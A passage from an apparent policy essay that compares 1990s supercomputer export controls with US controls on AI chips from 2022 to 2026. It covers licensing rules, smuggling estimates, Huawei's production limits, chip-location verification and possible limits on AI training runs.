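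Companies complained about how quickly the 2022 rule had taken effect and how hard it was to follow. One told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. It defended the short notice, saying a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers. In the 1990s Congress had imposed a six-month wait before officials could relax part of the computer rules. A delay is much riskier when a government is tightening rules, because buyers can use the time to place orders.

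The nuclear argument had also changed a little. In 2023 BIS wrote that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction. On this view, a chip could help a nuclear programme without running a physics simulation. BIS still mentioned exascale supercomputing, and the old APP measure remained in force alongside TPP. The 2023 text, for example, controls technology for building computers rated above 24 weighted teraflops.

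In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Manufacturers stack this fast memory and place it beside an AI chip to keep the chip supplied with data. Neither CTP nor APP, the performance measures used in supercomputer controls, included memory speed.

### Three tiers again

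In January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out worldwide licensing rules for AI chips. It divided countries into three groups, much as the 1996 rules had divided them into four. The United States and 18 allies faced few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo remained almost completely cut off. Most other countries could import a limited number of chips.

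Since 1996, South Korea had moved from Tier 2 to the group of closest allies, and India and Israel had risen from Tier 3 to the middle group. Poland was in the middle group both times.

In 1996, a Tier 2 country could buy any number of computers without a licence if each was below 10,000 MTOPS. The 2025 framework instead limited the total computing power each middle-group country could import, because a company training an AI model can spread the work over thousands of chips. Each country's allocation was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Under BIS guidance, chips sold under an ordinary licence would count against the host country's allocation, while approved data-centre companies could get their own.

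The framework also required licences to export the weights of some advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they can be copied like a program, so the framework controlled software as well as hardware.

None of the framework took effect in practice. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). Most of the framework's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

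But the government kept trying to control models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 order requiring Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

### The H20 and the H200

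In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 to China. It changed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. In December President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the H200 decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. Officials would now judge applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. It covered only exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau.

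The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for chips because of the sale.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch to confirm its speed.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.
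- The sale must not breach the existing rules on military users and prohibited uses.

Most of these conditions protect American supply or confirm what is being sold. A test laboratory can verify that a chip is an H200, but to learn what the buyer will calculate with it, the government relies largely on the seller and the customer, as it did in 1996. The October 2026 purchase of H200s by a Chinese university with military ties suggests that this weakness remains.

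Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the change could reduce the performance gap between restricted and available chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is a 6.7-fold reduction, which matches the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's. The difference between the two chips is far greater for 64-bit work, where Nvidia rates the H20 at about 1 teraflop and the H200 at 34. If it could get the chips, a laboratory that simulates explosions would therefore gain much more from the change than a Chinese AI company would.

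### Renting chips abroad

All these rules concerned the delivery of hardware, so a Chinese company could still, for example, rent time on chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet. On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule to restrict this, and it took effect three days later. In a press statement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Officials will judge each application on its merits. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Chips divided between data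 centres that work as a single system count together towards the limit.

The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served them above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, because it did not see them as the same kind of threat.

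The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. US-based companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule formally repealed most of the 2025 framework.

BIS again cited weapons of mass destruction, but only as one of several things a hostile government might use advanced AI for, such as cyber-espionage and disinformation. The government's official documents now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the rule is mainly about training and running AI models.

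### What the rules inherited

| Method | Computer controls of the 1990s | AI chip controls since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | MTOPS per computer | TPP and performance density per chip |
| Country tiers | Four tiers from 1996 | Three tiers in 2025, never enforced; country groups otherwise |
| Named buyers | Entity List from 1997 | The same list, with wider reach over foreign-made goods |
| End-use rules | Licence if the seller knew of weapons work | Licence for supercomputers in China and for large-scale remote access |
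| Advance notice | Ten days for officials to object | Up to 25 days for some chips |
| Checks on use | Usage logs and visits after delivery | Screening of remote users by the buyer |

The continuity is partly legal and institutional, since the same office administers both sets of rules and the chip limits are entries in the same control list as the old computer limits. But the end-use rules have changed. In the 1990s they applied to uses that the United States wanted to prevent, such as designing a nuclear weapon. The newer supercomputer rule applies to machines of a certain size, and the remote-access rule depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing. An exporter can establish these facts more easily than the purpose of a calculation, but the rules also cover a great deal of harmless work.

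For example, Nvidia rates the H20 at 44 teraflops on 32-bit numbers, so about 4,500 of them reach the 200-petaflop limit. A Chinese company that put that many in one hall to run a chatbot would have a supercomputer under the 2022 definition, even though its 64-bit speed would be only about 4.5 petaflops, less than a twentieth of the 64-bit limit.

### Do the rules still deny weapons simulation?

The Cox committee's figure of one million MTOPS equals one teraflop of 64-bit arithmetic, before the CTP formula's discount for additional processors. An H200 reaches 34 teraflops, about 34 times the committee's figure, or about 25 times after the discount for processors that share memory.

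Consumer cards reached this level long before the chip rules. Nvidia's GeForce GTX Titan, which went on sale in 2013 for $999, had a 64-bit speed of about 1.3 teraflops. The RTX 5090, which the Jinan supercomputing centre ordered in 2026, has about 1.6. It also has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 10-gigabyte grid from the earlier three-dimensional model.

Server processors are faster still. One with 128 cores running at 2.7 gigahertz, each doing 32 operations per cycle on 64-bit numbers, has a peak speed of about 11 teraflops. That gives it a TPP of about 700, less than half the lowest limit in the 2023 rule. A weapons laboratory that couldn't get any AI chips could therefore exceed the committee's figure with one ordinary processor, if it could find a seller.

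A limit on chip speed can no longer stop a state that has the codes and test data discussed earlier from modeling nuclear weapons. A gaming card alone isn't enough, because a laboratory also needs those codes and data, and the committee's figure was a minimum.

TPP is also a poor guide to which chips would help a weapons laboratory most. The table uses the manufacturers' ratings for standard 64-bit arithmetic, but some of these chips are up to twice as fast when they multiply large blocks of numbers.

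| Chip | TPP | 64-bit speed in teraflops | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 1 | Below the 2023 limits, but licence required since April 2025 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 1.6 | Above the 4,800 limit |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 34 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 82 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 56,000 | about 1.2 | Presumption of denial |

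The B300 is the most tightly restricted of the five chips, yet it runs conventional 64-bit simulations more slowly than the gaming card. The MI325X is the fastest of the five at this work, and officials may approve its sale. It belongs to the same family of AMD chips as the processors in El Capitan, the computer the Livermore laboratory uses to simulate American nuclear weapons. Refusing the B300 while considering the MI325X would be very odd if the chip limits were still mainly meant to deny weapons simulation.

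The mismatch has grown because AI companies are the main customers for these chips and have little use for 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years from the mid-2000s to 2025, while 64-bit speed took between 2 and 3.8 years to double, depending on the type of chip. Space on a chip is limited, and Nvidia increasingly used it for arithmetic on shorter numbers.

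### Getting 64-bit results from short numbers

A chip with weak 64-bit hardware can still produce accurate results by splitting each long number into short pieces. The best-known technique for this is the Ozaki scheme, and Nvidia has added a version of it to its math software.

A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits. An 8-bit integer can hold seven digits and a sign, so eight of these integers can hold all 53. To multiply two matrices (tables) of 64-bit numbers, a program splits each matrix into eight matrices of 8-bit integers, multiplies these in pairs without rounding errors, and adds up the results with the right weights. There are 64 possible pairs, but many of the products are too small to affect the answer, so the program usually needs only 36.

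A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second could therefore reach at most about 55 teraflops of 64-bit matrix multiplication, not counting the time needed to split and recombine the numbers. That is faster than the H200's standard 64-bit speed but slower than the 67 teraflops its specialised matrix units can reach.

Emulation helps much less with weapons codes built on a mesh. They do so little arithmetic per cell that their speed is often limited by how fast the chip can get data from memory, and splitting the numbers doesn't change that. Some codes solve large systems of equations in which matrix multiplication plays a bigger part, and emulation would suit those better. A laboratory can also do most of the work at low precision and use 64-bit arithmetic only to correct the errors, but it has to check that this is safe for each problem.

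So the B300's low 64-bit rating probably understates what a skilled laboratory could do with it, but outsiders can't tell by how much without knowing the laboratory's codes. This is a reason to control AI chips even if they have almost no 64-bit hardware. TPP is still a poor measure of the danger, because how much a chip helps depends as much on the calculation as on the chip.

### What the rules can still make harder

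The controls have more effect on very large machines. A laboratory that wanted 100 petaflops at 64 bits would need about 2,900 H200s, and it would have trouble buying that many through small dealers. But a single server with eight H200s has a peak speed of 272 teraflops, about 70 times that of the Livermore machine of 1998. The 2022 rule came too late to keep China from building exascale computers, which it already had running on its own chips, but it may have made further machines more expensive or less efficient.

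The Entity List and the supercomputer rule fit the original purpose better because they apply to known weapons developers and to machines large enough for demanding simulations. Both rules still depend on sellers finding out where the chips are going.

The remote-access rule adds the least, because a Chinese customer can rent up to 12 million TPP before the new licence requirement applies. H200 chips with that total TPP would deliver about 26 petaflops at 64-bit precision, nearly 7,000 times the speed of the 1998 Livermore machine. A weapons laboratory has a better reason than the rule to avoid renting, since it would have to run secret codes on a foreign company's computers.

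## Does the supercomputer record predict how AI chip controls will fare?

The supercomputer record only partly predicts how AI chip controls will fare. As with supercomputers, sellers lose track of chips after delivery, and officials cannot tell what a buyer calculates with them. But a weapons laboratory needed a few fast machines for a fixed job, while a company that wants to train a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of chips, and more each year, so a leak of a given size helps the company less. In late 2026 American firms had several times as much computing power as Chinese ones, although the best Chinese models were only months behind.

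### Sceptics and defenders

In *H200*, an essay on whether to sell that chip to China, James Lewis argues that the MTOPS limits failed and that officials are now repeating the mistake. Buyers got around the limits by combining chips that were each below the threshold. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to keep changing the threshold. And the restrictions gave China a reason to invest in its own chip industry, which Lewis now ranks third in the world by production. He makes similar arguments about satellites, encryption software and drones. When Washington refused to sell drones to Turkey, for example, Turkey built its own and became a competitor. Lewis thinks the United States would gain more by capturing foreign markets than by restricting sales.

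The record supports his first two complaints. It gives less support to the third, because China and India built their early supercomputers with imported chips, and China had several reasons to develop its own.

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, draw three lessons from CoCom, the Cold War suppliers' group. Lists of controlled goods tend to grow, which makes them harder to enforce and gives allies more reason to cheat. In the 1980s, for instance, the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The Soviet Union obtained much of the restricted technology anyway, through spies, front companies and willing Western firms. Enforcement also caused quarrels between allies, particularly when Washington punished foreign companies under American law. Lind and Mastanduno expect these problems to be worse with China.

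Analysts disagree about whether CoCom failed. Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", despite constant complaints about enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno cite a Pentagon official who estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Nobody knows how much of the lead would have existed without CoCom.

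The main case for controlling AI chips is that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, as Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024. Ansari (2026) summarises the reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Training takes place in large facilities that use a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Governments can keep a buyer from getting advanced chips, and they can count chips and operations. They have much less control over data and algorithms, which people can copy.

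The number of chips needed for a given AI ability falls every year, whereas physics sets a lower limit on how much uranium a bomb needs. Some advocates want governments to track AI chips as closely as enriched uranium, but this comparison makes chip controls look more promising than they are.

### Computing, data and know-how

Test data and proven codes often mattered more to a weapons laboratory than computing speed. AI developers also need data and skilled staff, but leading Chinese companies have both, so computing is more likely to be the scarce input for them than it was for most nuclear programmes.

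Chinese firms also make better use of the foreign technology they get than Soviet organisations did. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM computer. Lind and Mastanduno blame the Soviet economic system, more than CoCom, for the country's failure to turn foreign technology into good products of its own. Chinese firms have done much better, for example with solar panels and batteries.

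A company that lacks only chips can put each extra chip to work at once, so losing access to them hurts it more than it hurt a Soviet ministry. But the company's skills also help it manage with fewer or worse chips.

The sceptics' best example from the early years of the controls is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined its published code and found that Tencent had trained it on H20s, which Nvidia could then legally sell to China. Tencent saved computation by using only part of the model to process each piece of text. It also used 16-bit arithmetic and divided the model's stored values among many chips. Hunyuan-Large matched or beat the best openly available models of the time, including Meta's Llama 3.1, on several tests.

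Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software can defeat a hardware threshold. They showed that Tencent could train a good model on permitted chips, but not how much extra time or money this took. American developers can also use the same techniques on faster chips. The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the usual version of the H100, so using it was less of a handicap than one would expect from its speed rating.

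### A fixed need and a rising one

The Cox committee's figure of one million MTOPS for three-dimensional models did not change as computers improved, and a gaming card passed it 14 years after the committee's report. Any control meant to deny a fixed calculation has this problem, because ordinary hardware eventually becomes fast enough to run it.

A company that wants to stay among the leaders in AI needs a growing number of chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that OpenAI used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. It cites expert estimates that the number needed could reach millions by 2030.

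A rough calculation supports this. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips, as noted earlier, doubled about every 1.4 years, or grew 1.64-fold a year. If training runs stay the same length, the number of chips must grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.64, or about 2.4, each year. At that rate, 25,000 chips in 2023 would become about 13 million in 2030. Developers may not be able to afford such growth, but as long as the number rises at all, a country with a limited supply of chips falls further behind.

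The calculation is very different for a buyer who only wants a model with a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software. The number of chips needed for that ability falls as chips get faster and training methods get more efficient. Suppose better methods halve the necessary computation every year. Together with faster chips, that would cut the number of chips 3.3-fold a year, so a job that first took 25,000 chips would take about 70 five years later. If a developer has published a suitable model, the buyer doesn't need to train one.

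The supercomputer record is a good guide to AI chip controls meant to keep a dangerous ability from others permanently, but a poor guide to controls meant to keep the United States ahead. American officials have cited both aims, and a control can succeed at one while failing at the other.

### Many weak chips

In the 1990s, slow networks limited what a weapons laboratory could do with a cluster of ordinary computers. AI developers already train models on tens of thousands of connected chips, and a developer with slower chips can try to compensate by using more of them.

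Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is linking large numbers of weaker chips together. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of research by the institute Epoch AI, estimate that Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has half the performance of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of the newer B300. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, with faster links between nearby chips than between distant ones. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that at its annual conference in September, Huawei also presented a design for linking a million processors.

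Chinese companies say they can train large AI models on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by Meituan, a food-delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Even if the claim is true, the parameter count doesn't show how good the model is or how much the training cost. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and buggy, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them.

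The larger obstacle is the number of chips. Replacing 25,000 B300s would take at least 175,000 Ascend 950s, not counting losses from communication between chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. With a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as fast, Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

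Officials in the 1990s limited only the speed of each computer, so they had no comparable control over the number of computers. Today's speed limit for single chips has the weakness Lewis describes, but that weakness matters less as long as China cannot make or import enough chips of any kind.

### Who can make the chips

Only the United States and Japan made the fastest computers in the 1980s, but the computers' parts increasingly came from a mass market. Advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers at several stages of production. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Ansari names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only manufacturers of the most advanced processors in 2023. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese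 company was yet producing this memory in volume in November 2026, although Huawei was selling chips with memory from a source it did not name.

China will find this harder to get round than the old limits on complete computers. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made 7- and 5-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, but gets fewer usable chips from each batch than TSMC does. Somala and Bye think Chinese versions of the most advanced machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. According to Peddie, Huawei admitted in September that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

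Political conditions are worse for export controls now than in the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc never made up more than about a tenth of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals that chipmakers need. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with each government separately. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese firms used the resulting delays to stockpile lithography machines.

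Having few suppliers makes agreement easier to reach, but it also means one mistake can do a lot of damage. Galeev and Sastry note that TSMC may have made millions of advanced AI chips for Huawei despite the rules. If so, a single manufacturer supplied more computing power than small dealers could have smuggled.

### Location, quantity and use

Inspectors in the 1990s could find out where a computer was but not what it calculated. Locating AI chips may soon be easier. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and rated software for checking a chip's location as achievable in the near term.

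A trusted server sends the chip a question that only this chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not pass this test with a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

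This would help against the resale of chips from Malaysia to China, but not against a sale like the one to Chelyabinsk-70, which involved no diversion.

Checking how chips are used is much further off. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. A tamper-resistant counter built into each chip could also record how many operations it performs. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the counter and another four years before enough chips have it. Even if companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, coverage would not be wide before late 2031, and might not be until 2034.

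A reliable counter of computing operations would be more useful for controlling AI than it would have been for controlling nuclear weapons simulation. A regulator could use the number of operations in a training run to estimate roughly how capable the model will be, without seeing the code. The same count on a supercomputer would not have shown whether the machine was simulating a warhead or a storm.

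### Does denial build a rival industry?

Lewis's prediction looks right judged by sales inside China. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two Chinese companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, said in the autumn that its Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Glava Huawei* (2026).

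But a company's market share rises when a government shuts out its main competitor, even if the company's chips don't improve. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that argued against selling China a newer Nvidia chip, says Huawei lacks manufacturing capacity, not customers, because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. It also expects Beijing to create demand for domestic chips whatever Washington does. If that is right, selling China more Nvidia chips would do little to hold Huawei back. Huawei's admission about supply supports the claim that it lacks manufacturing capacity.

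In 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and predicted that the ratio would reach 17 by 2027. Somala and Bye found a sevenfold difference in 2026, which is consistent with a widening gap. But Huawei has since brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, so 17 may turn out to be too high. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and the total computing power it produces.

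A four-year lag is close to the Pentagon's estimate of how far the Soviet Union trailed in microelectronics in the mid-1980s. China is better placed to catch up than the Soviet Union was, because it has a large consumer market and engineers who have worked for leading foreign firms. Denying China chips has almost certainly given Chinese chip designers more customers and more government support. But limits on chipmaking equipment have so far kept them from using that support to produce enough chips.

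### Smuggling in 2026

The known illegal exports of the 1990s involved a few dozen computers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to one million chips. By comparison, Huawei's entire 2026 output is equivalent to at most about 750,000 H100s.

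Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a server travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan therefore records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The trade category also includes legal servers, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the prices are hard to explain without a large number of AI chips.

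The response was slow, as it had been in the 1990s. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study published on 2 December 2026, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI computing to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department added it and six other firms in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on 23 November. According to reports the study cites, the department had delayed the listing for months.

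### The gap in computing power

Rhodium Group also estimated how the gap would change under two American policies. In one, the government lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, it cracks down on smuggling and remote access and stops licensing H200 sales. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms could use, counting the chips those firms rent abroad.

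| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trade | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The study assumes that American policy does not affect Chinese chipmaking, which the sceptics dispute. If they are right, and strict enforcement makes Chinese chipmaking grow quickly while trade keeps it slow, the United States would have five times as much computing power as China in 2030 under either policy. Enforcement would still produce a larger lead in 2027, but China would end up with a stronger chip industry and a better chance of closing the gap later. If enforcement has little effect on Chinese chipmaking, it leaves the United States further ahead in both columns.

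Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled course between the two policies. It also thinks neither policy makes sense unless the government closes the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental.

These ratios are much smaller than the 25-fold difference between Nvidia's and Huawei's production. The ratios compare what each country's firms can use, while the production figure compares two companies' yearly output. But much of the gap between the figures probably comes from American chips that Chinese firms have bought, smuggled or rented.

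### The gap between the models

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the hardware suggests. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) put the American lead at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) also gave nine months as the possible gap. Even *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, quoted analysts who accepted that tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing.

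If training computation doubles every six months, a company with a sixth of its rival's computing power should be about 15 months behind. The actual gap is well under half that. This comparison is crude because a country's total computing power doesn't determine the size of its largest training run. Still, the comparison suggests Chinese developers have found other ways to keep up.

Parekh names three sources of help: smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). In November 2026 the American government and AI companies acted against all three at once. If the gap between American and Chinese models now widens to nine months or more, that will be the best evidence yet that access to American technology was keeping Chinese models close. If it doesn't, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

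Nobody can observe what would have happened without the chip controls, and the same problem affects the French hydrogen bomb and every other case in the nuclear record. Four years after the first chip limits, sceptics can point to a gap of only months. Defenders can reply that without them there might have been no gap at all, and that a lead of months is valuable if AI is about to speed up its own development.

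### Controls on a substitute

The supercomputer controls were partly meant to restrict simulation as a substitute for banned nuclear tests. AI developers face no similar ban, but people have begun to propose limits on large training runs. Rhodium Group describes an argument, which it associates with the American developer Anthropic, that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too.

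A developer subject to such a limit would have several substitutes. Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, describes four:

- It could take an existing model and improve it with a small amount of further training.
- It could use distillation to pass a large model's abilities on to a smaller one.
- It could train a model below the limit and enlarge it afterwards.
- It could let a finished model do more computation on each question, which often gives better answers.

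A developer could also secretly break the limit by splitting a training run among several data centres. An analysis that Ansari cites found that someone could, in theory, have disguised the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, as 58 separate jobs.

Weapons simulation was most useful to states that already had test data, and distillation is similarly most useful to someone with access to a powerful model. A limit on new training runs would leave existing models available, so the companies that had already built the largest ones would gain the most from distillation, much as the United States gained the most from simulation when testing stopped. But China could not buy American test data, whereas anyone with an account can collect a commercial model's answers. Companies are already trying to stop distillation, so a substitute for training is being controlled even though training itself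 is not limited.

A training limit would need a second control if governments wanted to keep everyone below a certain level of ability, because the substitutes would get better every year. Governments that only wanted to slow progress could tolerate some substitution. The test ban still constrained weapons designers who could simulate, because they did not trust a new warhead that had not been tested. Similarly, copying a stronger model's answers is unlikely to take a developer far beyond that model.

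Using more computation to answer each question is a bigger problem, because it can make a model more capable than its training alone would. It is also the hardest substitute to restrict, because developers use the same chips to answer ordinary customers' questions, and a limit would affect an enormous amount of harmless use. According to Ansari, nobody has yet worked out a comprehensive system for governing this kind of computing.

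Restricting the alternatives could also weaken a limit on training, just as denying other countries simulation gave them more reason to resume nuclear testing. A country that had accepted a training limit would be unlikely to accept one-sided restrictions on the alternatives. Both sides would have to give up the same things and be able to check that the other had done so.

AI has an advantage over nuclear testing on that point. Governments could detect most nuclear explosions with seismometers, but they could not use them to monitor a laboratory's computers, so the test ban and the computer controls needed separate inspections. Training and its computing-heavy substitutes both use AI chips. A trustworthy count of each country's chips would therefore put an upper limit on how much of either it could do, even if inspectors did not know what each chip was calculating. It would not limit gains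 from better algorithms.
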